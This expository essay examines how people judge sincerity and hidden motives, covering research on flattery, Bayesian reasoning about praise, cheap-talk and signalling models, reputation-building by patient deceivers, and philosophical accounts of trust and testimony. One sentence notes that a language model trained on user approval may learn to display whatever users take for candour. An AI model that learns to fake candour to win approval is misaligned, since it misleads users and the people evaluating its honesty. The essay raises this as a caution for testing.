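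The meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) reports that most studies find that using persuasion knowledge makes people judge marketers less favourably, though results vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues found in 61 papers that telling people content is sponsored also tends to reduce its credibility. But the four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* show that persuasion knowledge can also make a persuader more credible. Knowing how sellers work includes knowing which of their practices are reasonable. For example, someone who knows how publishers trim reviews for book jackets may distrust a quotation full of ellipses but trust one that appears whole.

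### Flattery

Edward Jones, who ran the Castro experiments with Harris, had already written a book on flattery, *Ingratiation* (1964). Ingratiation means trying to make someone like you for your own gain while hiding that aim. People do it by giving compliments, agreeing, doing favours and presenting themselves attractively. Jones pointed out that the more ingratiators need someone's goodwill, the more reason they have to flatter and the more reason that person has to suspect them. An employee who tells her boss that his speech was brilliant is therefore more suspect than a boss who says the same to an employee, even if both mean it.

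Randall Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis found that ingratiation, such as flattery, generally improves people's opinions of the ingratiator. The effect is weaker when the motive is transparent, as Jones's dilemma implies, and stronger on the person receiving it than on bystanders.

Bystanders are especially harsh towards people who are kind only to those with power. In experiments published in 1998, Roos Vonk asked people for their impressions of someone who behaved pleasantly towards superiors and unpleasantly towards subordinates. They found such a person slimy and disliked him. His rudeness to subordinates shows that he isn't pleasant to everyone, so the hope of advantage becomes the best explanation for his kindness to superiors.

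One way to judge a friend's praise for your essay is to find out how she talks about essays by people who can do nothing for her. If she praises those as warmly, she probably isn't praising yours to get a favour, but her praise also tells you less about your essay, because she may praise everything. If she is usually hard to please but praises yours, either your essay is unusually good or she has a reason to be nice to you. You would have to look at the essay, or at what she wants, to decide which.

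The person being flattered is usually less able to make such comparisons. She sees how the flatterer treats her, while a colleague may also see how he treats the intern. She also has to think of a reply, which leaves her less attention for his motives. Campbell and Kirmani's results fit this explanation, since busy customers were more trusting only when the motive wasn't obvious.

Vanity also seems to affect how people judge praise. Vonk returned to the question in 2002 and argued that people believe flattery because it lets them think well of themselves. People might also believe flattery without any wishful thinking at the time. If you already think your essay is excellent, you would expect an honest reader to say so, and your friend's praise needs no further explanation. A bystander who found the essay dull needs another explanation and may suspect flattery. Both of you may be reasoning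 sensibly from your opinions of the essay, but yours is more likely to be inflated.

An experiment could test whether targets of flattery are less sceptical than bystanders because of distraction or self-regard. Experimenters could give targets plenty of time to consider the flatterer's motives, and praise them for something they know they did badly. If distraction is the main cause, extra time should make targets nearly as sceptical as bystanders. If targets believe praise because it matches their opinion of themselves, time should make little difference, but praise for work they think is poor should make them suspicious. If they are vain in the stronger sense of wanting to believe praise, they should welcome it even when it is undeserved.

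Agreement is harder to recognise as ingratiation than praise is. Most people think their own opinions are right, so they can attribute agreement to the other person's good judgement. Agreement can also pass as ordinary conversation, while a compliment is more noticeable. If a junior colleague backs your proposal in a meeting, you may not wonder why unless you learn that he backed the opposite proposal in front of your rival.

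Flattery may affect even people who see through it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) gave participants a leaflet from a shop that complimented their sense of style and invited them to buy its clothes. The motive was plain, since the leaflet was advertising and its writer could not have known how the reader dressed. When participants considered their opinion of the shop carefully, they rated it lower because the compliment seemed insincere, but their implicit attitude, meaning their immediate and automatic evaluation, was more favourable.

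Chan and Sengupta concluded that the two attitudes exist side by side, and that the favourable one can influence later choices. A more cautious interpretation is that people first react with pleasure and then correct for the motive if they have time, much like the incomplete correction Gilbert and Malone describe. Under either interpretation, a compliment may still have an effect after the recipient has judged it insincere, so it is better to put off a purchase or a favour than to rely on having seen through the flattery. Evidence from a shop's leaflet may not apply to praise from a friend, though, because the hurt of discovering that a friend was insincere could outweigh the pleasure.

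### Seeing selfishness in real kindness

People also make the opposite mistake and see ulterior motives that aren't there. *The Sinister Attribution Error* (Kramer, 1994) draws on research into people who feel self-conscious or believe that others are evaluating them. These people overestimate how much attention others pay to them, so they take others' behaviour too personally and become more distrustful of their motives. For example, an employee on probation may think a colleague is offering to help so that he can check her work, when he offers to help everybody.

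Clayton Critcher and David Dunning (2011) argued that cynicism can also protect a general belief about human nature. People who think that self-interest drives most behaviour tend to reinterpret selfless acts as selfish, when they ought to revise their belief. For example, if a man gives up his weekends to teach children to read, an observer might decide that he wants to impress his neighbours. The observer can then keep the belief and count the man's teaching as another instance of self-interest.

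Kindness is easy to reinterpret as self-interest because almost any kind act brings the giver something, if only thanks or a pleasant feeling, but that benefit may not be why they did it. A man who volunteers to help children may enjoy his neighbours' respect and still have gone for the children's sake. To find out, you would have to know whether he would have gone if nobody had heard about it. If he openly admits that he also likes the company, he has mixed motives but no ulterior one.

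The same person can be too trusting in one case and too cynical in another. She may believe a compulsory farewell speech because she is busy listening to it, then dismiss a neighbour's gift because she has been thinking about an earlier quarrel. In each case she settles on the explanation that comes to mind first. General advice to be more suspicious would help her judge the speech but make her even more likely to misjudge the gift, much as extra suspicion helps people catch lies but also leads them to reject more truths. She would do better to ask what else could explain the behaviour, and what she would expect to see if that explanation were right.

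As with lies, how much suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common ulterior motives are, which may be hard to learn from experience. Someone who believes a flatterer may discover the mistake when the flatterer asks for something, but someone who dismisses a friend's sincere praise may never find out it was sincere, because the friend may just stop offering it.

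## When words, costs and track records are evidence of a motive

How much a compliment should change your mind depends on how often the same person would have paid it anyway. Bayes' rule, which Jennings applied to assigned essays, is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 40% chance means odds of 2:3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, even if it sounds impressive.

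### What a compliment is worth

Suppose 40% of essays like yours are good. A candid reader praises 90% of the good ones and 30% of the weak ones, because she sometimes misjudges an essay or feels generous. Her praise is three times as likely for a good essay as for a weak one, so it raises the odds that yours is good from 2:3 to 6:3, or from 40% to 67%. A reader bent on pleasing you praises 98% of good essays and 90% of weak ones. Her praise is only 1.09 times as likely for a good essay, so it raises the chance that yours is good from 40% to 42%. If you think your friend is equally likely to be either kind of reader, her praise raises that chance to 51%.

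The reader's verdicts are also evidence of whether she is candid or a pleaser. The candid reader praises 54% of all the essays she sees and the pleaser praises 93%, so praise makes it more likely that she is a pleaser and criticism makes it less likely. The table shows how much each verdict changes the probability, starting from even odds.

| What she does | Likelihood ratio, candid to pleaser | Chance that she is candid |
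|---|---|---|
| Praises one essay | 0.58 | 37% |
| Praises three separate essays | 0.19 | 16% |
| Criticises one essay | 6.8 | 87% |
| Praises an essay you know is good | 0.92 | 48% |
| Praises an essay you know is weak | 0.33 | 25% |

These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why her track record matters. If she has praised three earlier essays, her praise for a new one raises the chance that it is good to only 45%. If she criticised the last one, the chance rises to 62%. Praise for work you know is weak is also evidence about her motive, because a candid reader would seldom give it, while almost any reader would praise a good essay.

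This calculation separates readers who respond to quality from readers who don't, which is not quite the same as separating the sincere from the insincere. An enthusiast who honestly loves nearly everything might praise essays exactly as often as the pleaser does, and then you couldn't tell from any number of compliments which of them your friend was. You would need to look at something they do at different rates, such as praising the essay when you aren't there.

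### Criticism on a ration

In the example, one criticism is strong evidence of candour because the pleaser criticises only 7% of the essays she reads. Once she realises that criticism earns trust, she has a reason to criticise more. If she criticises a quarter of them, one criticism raises the chance that a reader is candid to only 65%. If she criticises 46%, as the candid reader does, a criticism is no evidence either way. She may lose little by criticising more, because she can choose whom and what to criticise. She could save her praise for people whose help she needs, or criticise your punctuation and praise your argument.

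*Marginal Reputation* (2024) deals with a general version of this problem, in which listeners know what a speaker said in the past but not the facts she was speaking about. They can see how often she sends each message, but that doesn't show how she decides which one to send. For example, two film critics may each pan half the films they see, one because those films are bad and the other because their studios don't buy advertisements in his paper.

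You would have to watch some of the films to tell the critics apart. In the essay case, suppose the pleaser now praises 54% of essays whatever their quality. Criticism of an essay you know is weak then raises the chance that your friend is candid from 50% to 60%, while criticism of one you know is good lowers it to 18%. Criticism is therefore still evidence about her candour when you can check whether it was deserved, but people usually ask for an opinion because they can't judge the work themselves.

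### When cheap talk is informative

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it, whether it is true or false, has no direct consequence for the speaker. The message can affect what happens only by changing what the listener believes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different can still be believable if she is vague. She tells the listener only which range the truth lies in, and the ranges can be narrower if the two people want similar things.

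Suppose your essay deserves a mark between 0 and 100, with every mark equally likely. Your friend knows the mark and wants to encourage you, so she wants you to believe it is ten points higher. If you believed the mark she gave you, she would add ten. You would learn to subtract ten, so she would add twenty, and exact marks would soon be useless.

She can still honestly call the essay "weak" if it deserves less than 30 and "good" if it deserves more. Your best guess is then the middle of the range, which is 15 for "weak" and 65 for "good". If the essay deserves exactly 30, she would like you to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so she has no preference between the words. If it deserves less than 30, she prefers that you guess 15, and if it deserves more, she prefers 65, so she never gains by using the wrong word.

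Her praise is less precise than her criticism here, because "good" covers 70 marks and "weak" only 30. If she wanted you to overrate the essay by only two marks, she could credibly use up to five grades. If she wanted you to overrate it by 25 or more, you could learn nothing from her grade.

Cheap talk can also fail between people who want the same thing. If you ignore what your friend says, she has no reason to choose her words with care, and if she chooses them carelessly, you have no reason to listen. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because neither of you can do better by changing your behaviour alone. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the two extreme cases. When interests coincide, there is also an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything, but when one person's gain is always the other's loss, talk achieves no more than babbling.

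A flatterer's praise can be as uninformative as an opponent's words, even though her interests are not directly opposed to yours. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, says that cheap talk is informative only if speakers with different information want different responses. A job applicant wants the highest wage whether or not he is able, so an employer learns nothing from his claim to be able. Similarly, someone who wants you to think as highly as possible of your essay, however bad it is, will always praise it as warmly as possible.

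You may learn more from a friend by asking her to compare things. Sobel describes work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, who showed that a speaker can sometimes credibly rank things when she could not credibly rate any of them. If you give your friend two essays and ask which is better, she can't choose both. This works best if she has no special reason to favour one, such as having helped with it or knowing that you prefer it. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, experts pandered to the people they advised, who only partly discounted the advice. Openness about the experts' incentives could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice.

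Most participants in that experiment showed some reluctance to lie, and Sobel mentions other experiments in which some people would not lie even for money. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this reluctance between the two extremes that economists had mostly studied, in which people can either lie freely or not lie at all. A hearer can therefore expect to learn more from ordinary conversation than from pure cheap talk. But shameless speakers feel no such reluctance, and they are the ones hearers most need to recognise.

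### Costs that the insincere would not pay

Michael Spence's 1973 model of education shows how a signal can be believable because it is harder for some people to send than for others. Employers can see a worker's education but not their ability. Suppose employers pay graduates a premium worth 10 to any worker, and the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing 6 for an able worker and 14 for a less able one. Only able workers will get the degree, so employers can take it as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. If the effort were equivalent to losing 6 for everyone, everyone would get the degree and employers couldn't use it to judge ability.

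Sending the signal must therefore leave the insincere worse off and the sincere better off. It isn't enough for the signal to be hard to send. The biologist Amotz Zahavi independently proposed the same condition for animals. Large antlers, for example, can show a deer's strength because a weak deer would find them harder to carry. Honest signallers still give something up to send the signal. Sobel explains that in the standard model, everyone except those at the bottom would be better off if others could see the truth directly.

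The same reasoning applies to apologies. Suppose a man has forgotten a friend's birthday. Her forgiveness is worth 100 to him if he cares about the friendship, and 20 if he only wants to avoid an awkward dinner. Saying "sorry" takes almost no effort, so he would do it in either case. Giving up a weekend to make amends is a loss of 50 to him, so he would do it only if he cared. In this case the loss is the same whatever his motive, and the act is informative because a sincere man has more to gain.

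In *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (2009), Ohtsubo and Watanabe found that people judged apologies more sincere when the person apologising made a sacrifice. That is evidence about how people judge apologies, and they may be wrong if they misjudge the sacrifice, for example when a man gives an expensive bouquet that he can easily afford.

A sacrifice shows how much someone wants a result better than it shows why he wants it. A man who gives up his weekend to earn a friend's forgiveness values it more than the weekend, but he may value it because she is about to choose a business partner. When an ulterior motive is strong enough, an insincere person will give up as much as a sincere one. A gift worth a month's wages is poor evidence of affection if the recipient is about to rewrite her will, though it would be good evidence if the giver could gain nothing else by it.

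Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions can make people trustworthy when calculation would not. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason to be honest even if nobody would find out. Others would want her as a partner, but only if they could tell that she has such feelings. Frank thought they partly can, because signs such as blushing are hard to produce at will. The lie-detection experiments give little reason to rely on such signs in strangers. His argument is more convincing for people who have known each other long enough to see how the other person acts when cheating would be easy.

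Another sign of commitment is that someone helps without first working out what she will have to give up. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak modelled this in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). One person can check how tempting it is to let the other down before deciding whether to help, and the other can see whether she checked. Suppose your friendship is worth 30 to a friend, and that doing you a favour means giving up 2 nine times out of ten and 100 the tenth time. If she checks first, she will refuse when she would have to give up 100. If she always agrees without checking, she gives up 11.8 on average, which is less than the friendship is worth to her. If the rare refusal would hurt you badly, for instance because you would be in hospital, you have reason to insist on a friend who doesn't check.

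In two experiments, Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) found that people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who helped without calculating also proved more trustworthy afterwards than those who calculated and then helped, so observers were right to trust them more. Helping without calculating was therefore evidence of trustworthiness even though it may have been an act, at least with the modest sums people risk in a laboratory.

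Some claims need no costly signal because only a truthful person can support them. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least as well as she has just played, but not that she plays no better, since she might be holding back. When such proof is easy to give, failing to give it is informative too. The best pianists will play to show how good they are, the next best will play so that nobody takes them for worse, and eventually a refusal to play suggests that someone plays badly. Similarly, a friend can prove that she read your essay to the end, but not that she liked it.

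### Hidden enemies with perfect records

A long record of honesty seems to be stronger evidence of a person's motives than any single gesture. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how a speaker builds such a record when listeners are unsure of his motives and can judge him only by what he does. The speaker is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who gains when the listener makes a mistake. The friend always tells the truth, while the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

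Suppose a new acquaintance gives you a tip every week, and you always find out afterwards whether it was true. In most weeks a false tip would gain him £1 at your expense, but in one later week he will advise you about your savings, and a false tip would gain him £1,000. If he lies in the first week, he makes £1 and you never listen to him again. If he wants to cheat you and can wait, he will therefore give you true tips until the week he advises you about your savings.

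Suppose you start with even odds that someone is a friend or an enemy, and he gives you ten true tips about small matters. Your conclusion should depend on how likely an enemy would have been to do the same.

| How often an enemy would tell the truth about small matters | Chance that he is a friend after ten true tips |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 50% |

Ten true tips from a source are strong evidence that he is not a careless enemy, who would almost certainly have given himself away by now. They don't help distinguish a patient enemy from a friend, because both would have given the same tips. The likelihood ratio between those two is 1, and a hundred more true tips would not change the odds.

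The tips show that he knows what he is talking about, but people can easily mistake evidence of his knowledge for evidence of his goodwill. He has not lied, since the tips were true and he believed them, but he hid his reason for giving them.

You needn't treat everyone with a good record as an enemy. If 95% of the people who give you tips are friends, you can still be 95% sure that this one is a friend after ten true tips, but the tips haven't made you any surer. They would have if he had sometimes had a strong reason to lie. Honesty is better evidence when it means giving up a large, immediate gain than when little is at stake, just as an apology is better evidence when it involves a sacrifice. Even then, he might be an enemy waiting for a larger gain.

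Trust followed by exploitation is common in such models, as Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note in their work on managing and exploiting secret intelligence sources. People also protect their credibility in experiments. In *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), a leader knew more than her followers about the likely returns on a joint venture, and often gained more than they did when everyone invested. Leaders sometimes did not advise their followers to invest, even when that advice might have been profitable, because they wanted to remain credible. A follower who sees a leader hold back can't easily tell whether she is concerned for the group or for her own future influence.

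In Sobel's theory, a speaker's wish to stay credible also benefits the listener. Even an enemy gives you useful information while he is building his reputation, which is one reason long relationships can work without binding contracts. He is more likely to lie when the stakes suddenly rise or the relationship is about to end, because he then has less to lose.

One precaution is to start with small stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies this in a model where the listener has the hidden motive. For example, a manufacturer who understands demand might recommend prices to a retailer who may secretly want higher ones. If their interests might differ greatly, the best arrangement for both is to start with small decisions and move gradually to larger ones. The greater the possible conflict, the smaller the first decisions should be and the faster they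 should grow.

At each stage of this arrangement, a biased retailer may follow the recommendation to protect her reputation or reveal her bias by setting the price she prefers, so detecting her can take time. Each time a retailer follows the recommendation, the manufacturer has a little more reason to trust her, because some biased retailers would have set their preferred price by then. Starting small limits early losses in any case, but it provides evidence about motives only if the early stakes are large enough to tempt some people.

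### Honest advisers who distort their advice

Concern for reputation can also make honest people say things they don't believe. Sobel's model assumed that friends always tell the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped that assumption and asked what an honest adviser would do if she wanted people to listen to her in future. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. If she had given her real opinion, people would have doubted her next piece of advice.

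Morris also mentions a journal editor who asks a referee whether a paper is good. The referee may be fair, or she may be a partisan who wants the paper published whatever its quality. Suppose that half of all papers are good, that a referee's private judgement is right three times out of four, and that the editor starts with even odds that she is fair. If partisans recommend every paper and fair referees report honestly, the editor should draw these conclusions once he learns how good the paper was:

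| The referee's report | Chance that she is fair if the paper was good | Chance that she is fair if the paper was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the paper | 43% | 20% |
| Rejects the paper | 100% | 100% |

A partisan referee would recommend the paper, so a fair referee loses credibility by recommending it, even if she turns out to be right, and gains credibility by rejecting it, even if she is wrong. If she thinks the paper is good, she has to choose between helping it now and having more influence over later papers. She will sometimes reject a good paper if the later ones matter enough to her.

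This can defeat its own purpose, because when fair referees reject more papers, a recommendation looks even more partisan and partisans have less to gain by making one. If the fair referee cares enough about future influence, reports carry no information about the paper or the referee. Morris points out that this is certain only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones.

Even a friend who loves your essay may invent a fault in it if you have told her that you can't stand flatterers, so that you will believe her when she praises your next one. Her criticism would be insincere, although her motive would be to help you.

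Considering an adviser's motives still has benefits. In Morris's model, biased advisers may give less biased advice to protect their reputations, and listeners may learn who is biased. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest opinions depends on the case. Morris also assumes that everyone knows which way a biased adviser would lean. If the bad adviser wanted the listener to get things wrong, as in Sobel's model, honesty would not make a good adviser look bad. Advisers would also find it easier to stay honest if they could later prove what they had known, or if they disliked lying for its own sake. The model therefore applies best to matters of judgement, such as the quality of a paper or an essay, where an adviser has no proof to offer.

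### What happens when people reward a sign of sincerity

Advisers in Morris's model plan how to look unbiased, but a sign of sincerity can also lose its value without anyone planning to deceive. Suppose 80% of sincere salespeople mention a flaw in what they are selling and only 20% of insincere ones do. A customer who thinks a salesperson is 50% likely to be sincere can raise that estimate to 80% after hearing about a flaw. If the shop notices that customers buy more after hearing about a flaw, it may teach all its staff to mention one. Suppose 95% of sincere staff and 90% of insincere staff then do so. Hearing about a flaw now raises the customer's estimate to only 51%, although most of the staff may think they are just following good practice.

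The shop could have a similar effect without teaching anybody, by keeping only the salespeople who mention flaws. Suppose 40 of its 50 sincere salespeople do so, and 10 of its 50 insincere ones. Customers are better off after the others leave, because 80% of the staff are now sincere. But everyone who remains mentions flaws, so the remark no longer helps a customer recognise the 10 who are insincere. The improvement may not last, because recruits who know what the shop looks for will mention flaws whether or not they are sincere.

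Sobel notes that biologists' models of animal signals don't assume that an animal consciously chooses a display. Natural selection favours the displays that bring more offspring, whatever the animal intends, if it intends anything. Similarly, developers who train a language model on users' approval reward whatever users take for candour, so anyone testing whether the model is candid needs evidence that the training did not reward.

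Once people start rewarding a sign of sincerity, it is more likely to stay reliable if insincere people still lose something by faking it. Any salesperson can learn to mention a scratch on a table. Telling a customer that the shop across the road sells a better table for less money is harder to imitate, because it loses the sale. A patient salesperson might still do it to win the customer's trust before she furnishes a whole house, but he would have to give up a sale each time.

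## Trusting a person beyond the evidence

Suppose you tell the friend who praised your essay that, given her record, you are 70% sure she meant it. Your estimate may be sensible, but she would probably be hurt, because she wanted you to believe her and you treated her remark only as evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether her complaint is fair. You have judged her sincerity properly if that only means predicting whether her words match her thoughts, but you may owe her more than a good estimate if trusting her involves more than prediction.

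### What people expect from those they trust

The political scientist Russell Hardin treated trust as similar to prediction. In his view, you trust someone when you think it is in her interest to take your interests into account, typically because she wants your relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, repeats Hardin's example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could rely on Kant's daily walk as they would on a clock. They did not trust him to walk past, because he didn't do it for their sake.

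Hardin's account fits a shopkeeper and her regular customers well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes an employer who treats the women on his staff decently so that they will stay and he can daydream about having sex with them. Hardin's account fits him less well, because he has an interest in keeping the women reasonably content, but hardly anyone would call him trustworthy. Hardin could reply that the women also have an interest in being respected, which the employer ignores. But if so, wanting a relationship to last is not enough to make someone trustworthy.

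Annette Baier thought that people who trust someone rely on that person's goodwill towards them, and that this is why they feel betrayed when the goodwill fails. One objection is that a confidence trickster also relies on his victim's goodwill, without trusting her. Another is that people trust strangers to behave decently without supposing the strangers feel anything for them. Goodwill is also an uncertain guide to sincerity, since people tell white lies out of kindness.

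In 1996, Karen Jones described trust as a kind of optimism. You feel optimistic about the other person's goodwill and competence, and expect her to be moved by the thought that you are counting on her. This affects how you interpret what she does, so if she arrives late, you assume that the train was delayed, while someone who distrusts her assumes that she doesn't care. Jones recognised that this makes trusting people easier to fool. Her account explains how trust can go beyond the evidence, but a feeling that changes how you read the evidence could be misplaced from the start.

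Richard Holton argues that trust is reliance combined with a readiness to feel betrayed, which people have towards those they hold responsible but not towards objects. His main example is a drama exercise in which you close your eyes, fall backwards and let the group catch you. You may decide to trust them even if you are quite unsure that they will catch you. Critics have replied that being ready to feel betrayed doesn't show that the feeling would be justified. A man might feel betrayed when a stranger on the bus doesn't offer him her umbrella, even though she owed him nothing.

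Katherine Hawley held that you trust someone to do something when you believe she has a commitment to do it and you rely on her to meet it. You distrust her when you believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. If there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Hawley gave the example of colleagues who might be planning to buy her champagne. They wouldn't want her to trust them to do it, because they mean it as a treat and wouldn't be letting her down if they forgot.

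Hawley's account seems the most useful of these for judging what people say. If your friend agrees to give you an honest opinion of your essay, she has committed herself to saying what she thinks, however she feels about you. She has made no such commitment to you if you overhear her praising the essay to somebody else. The account leaves open how you can tell whether she will keep a commitment she has made.

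### Trusting people you know nothing about

Faulkner uses an experiment called the Trust Game to ask how trust can be reasonable when you have almost nothing to base a prediction on. You have £100 and may give any of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies your gift by four, and the stranger decides how much to return. If you give everything and she splits the £400, you each end up with £200. But if you play only once and she wants only money, she will keep it all. Hardin's account gives you no reason to expect otherwise, because there is no relationship to preserve. If you also want only money, giving everything makes sense only if you think she is more than 50% likely to split it. Yet people mostly cooperate in such experiments.

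David Gauthier argued that cooperating is rational because people who are willing to cooperate with one another get more chances to do so. Faulkner replies that they would need to recognise each other, or at least know that most people are like them, and cheats benefit from looking cooperative. He compares cheats to viceroy butterflies, which blue jays could safely eat but avoid because they look like bad-tasting monarchs. How many mimics a population contains depends on how it evolved, so nobody can work out by reasoning alone that most strangers will cooperate.

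Faulkner's own answer builds on Bernard Williams's claim that a society needs people who value trustworthiness for its own sake. Someone with a trusting attitude presumes that a stranger will do the right thing, and Faulkner thinks this presumption makes it reasonable to hand over the money without any evidence about her in particular. General worries, such as the thought that everybody likes money, don't defeat the presumption, though knowing that this stranger always puts profit first normally would.

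He also thinks that trusting a person is more basic than trusting her to do a particular thing. In one of his examples, a thirsty traveller asks for water from the well outside a house. The owner refuses and goes indoors. The traveller thinks the owner has let him down, but the well is poisoned and the owner has gone to fetch clean water. If the traveller had simply trusted the owner, he would have expected the right response to his need, whatever it turned out to be. Similarly, someone who trusts a friend to be a good reader may have to accept criticism when she hoped for praise.

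This convincingly describes how decent people think, but it is less convincing as a proof that they are reasonable. A traveller in a town full of swindlers could have the same attitude and lose all his money. Faulkner accepts that trust could break down and that people are lucky to live in better times. If so, the presumption is reasonable partly because of what the times are like, and people have evidence about that.

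### Taking someone's word

When a friend tells you that she liked your essay, she gives you evidence of her opinion. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that she also gives you her assurance. She openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and this gives you a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view of testimony. Hinchman similarly argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) that a speaker who tells you something invites your trust, and that understanding the invitation gives you a reason to believe her unless something counts against it.

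Telling someone something differs from influencing their beliefs by other means. Suppose your friend leaves her copy of your essay on the table, covered in admiring notes. If you learn that she put it there for you to find, the notes become worse evidence, because she may have written them for show. But when she tells you that she admired the essay, she is open about wanting you to believe her. She expects you to recognise this and to hold her to what she said. If you only calculate how often she is right, you get some use out of her words but don't accept her assurance. Moran compares this to treating an apology as good evidence of remorse without accepting the apology.

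Liars give assurances too, and people also vouch for things they are in no position to know. Faulkner (2021) raises both problems in *The presumption of assurance* and argues that an assurance gives the hearer a reason for belief only once we recognise that hearers trust what speakers tell them. A swindler who guarantees an investment takes responsibility for it as openly as an honest broker does, and it is hard to see why his guarantee should count for anything unless the investor has some grounds for thinking him sincere.

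In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) makes the most detailed case for requiring grounds to trust a speaker. She rejects the idea that hearers have a right to assume, without any assessment, that a speaker is trustworthy. That would make "someone told me so" a complete defence of a belief, which in her view licenses gullibility. Hearers need grounds only for thinking that the speaker is sincere in this remark and competent, meaning that if the speaker sincerely said such a thing, it would be true. They don't have to prove that people in general tell the truth.

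Her standard is less demanding than it sounds. Hearers may assume a speaker is sincere as long as they stay alert, even unconsciously, for signs that she isn't. They may also assume she is competent on simple matters, such as what she had for breakfast or what she likes, but not on matters where people often go wrong. By this standard, you could accept your friend's word that she enjoyed your essay if nothing seemed amiss, but you would need to know more about her before accepting that it will win a prize.

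Fricker was too confident that hearers could detect insincerity. She thought that a speaker's manner very often betrays it, since few people are expert at pretending. Bond and DePaulo's finding that judges barely beat chance at detecting lies suggests otherwise. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) uses research on lie detection to argue that monitoring speakers is about as reliable as trusting them blindly.

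That is a serious objection to watching people's faces, but Fricker also asked hearers to work out why the speaker would say such a thing. An investor who notices that the broker earns a commission isn't relying on his manner. Even if hearers monitor badly, it doesn't follow that they need no grounds for trust. Perhaps they should look for better grounds, or be less confident.

Moran and Fricker may both be right if evidence determines how confident you should be in a belief, while assurance determines who is responsible if it proves false. Suppose you see an email in which your friend tells her sister that your essay was wonderful. That is probably better evidence of her opinion than a compliment to your face, but if she was joking, you have no complaint against her, because she didn't tell you anything. You would have a complaint if she had said it to you without meaning it. An assurance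 can also be evidence, since people who expect to be held responsible for a statement have a reason to be careful with it.

Your friend might still object that you are treating her only as a source of evidence, even if you count her conscience among the things that make her reliable. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, tentatively suggests an alternative. If you intend to go to a lecture tomorrow, you expect to be there because the topic interests you, not because you have checked how often you keep your plans. Similarly, you could expect a friend to tell you the truth because you are counting on her and she knows it. You would be taking her reasons into account much as you do your own, assuming that she is competent and means well. Hieronymi admits that this is only a sketch, but it describes a way of believing someone that isn't mere calculation. A history of broken promises could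 still undermine the assumption behind it.

### Why the value of trust is not a reason to believe

People often give reasons for trusting someone that have nothing to do with whether that person will do what they are trusted to do. They say that friends ought to trust each other, or that a team can't function without trust. Hieronymi argues that such reasons can't support full trust. To trust someone fully to do something, you have to believe that she will do it, and you can believe something only for reasons that you take to bear on whether it is true. That trust is important to your friendship doesn't bear on whether your friend will keep your secret, so it can't be your reason for believing that she will.

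It can be a reason to tell her the secret anyway. Hieronymi calls this entrusting, and thinks someone in the drama exercise who doubts the group but lets herself fall is doing the same. Holton would call both cases trust. To support distinguishing entrusting from trust, Hieronymi imagines that you and she have agreed to meet for dinner. You then hear that all her friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening, so you doubt that she will come, but you decide to trust her and go to the restaurant. When she arrives and hears the story, she may be more bothered by your doubt than impressed by your decision.

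The difference matters most when trusting means believing what someone says. You can decide to fall backwards even if you doubt that anyone will catch you, but you can't decide to believe your friend's account of what happened to be nice to her. Holton thought that you could decide to trust her to speak truthfully and come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi replied that you would then know that your belief came from a process unconnected to its truth, and that if you were rational you would lose the belief.

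Her conclusion depends on a strict notion of trust, and she grants that people also use the word more loosely. If you tell an important secret to somebody unreliable, you have in one sense trusted her a great deal, because you have risked a great deal. But people who ask to be believed want trust in the strict sense. The strict notion also shows a weakness in Faulkner's solution to the Trust Game. Valuing trust can give you a reason to hand £100 to a stranger, but it can't by itself give you a reason to believe that she will return any of it.

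Trust that changes the other person's behaviour is a more complicated case. Philip Pettit pointed out that most people want others to think well of them. Visibly relying on someone shows that you think well of her, which gives her a reason to live up to your opinion. You can therefore have a reason to rely on people even without evidence that they were already trustworthy. What philosophers call therapeutic trust is similar. Parents may lend a teenager the car while suspecting that he may misuse it, hoping that their trust will make him more responsible.

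Here the usefulness of trust does bear on what will happen. If lending your son the car without conditions raises the chance that he will bring it back on time from 50% to 80%, you have grounds to be fairly confident once you have lent it. Hieronymi's argument allows for this, because your reason for belief is now the effect of your trust on him, not the value of trusting him. Faulkner objects that the wish to be well thought of may be weaker than the wish for money, and that you can't know which is stronger in a complete stranger. He adds that supposing someone is honest for the sake of applause is a poor compliment.

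Pettit's mechanism also makes it tempting to act more confident in your son than you are, because he is more likely to respond if he thinks you already believe in him. You would then be expressing a belief you don't have, for a reason you would rather he didn't know. Admitting your doubts is more honest and might still work. Hieronymi suggests that a person who thinks your doubts are fair may welcome the chance to prove himself, while one who thinks they are unfair may resent being treated as a project.

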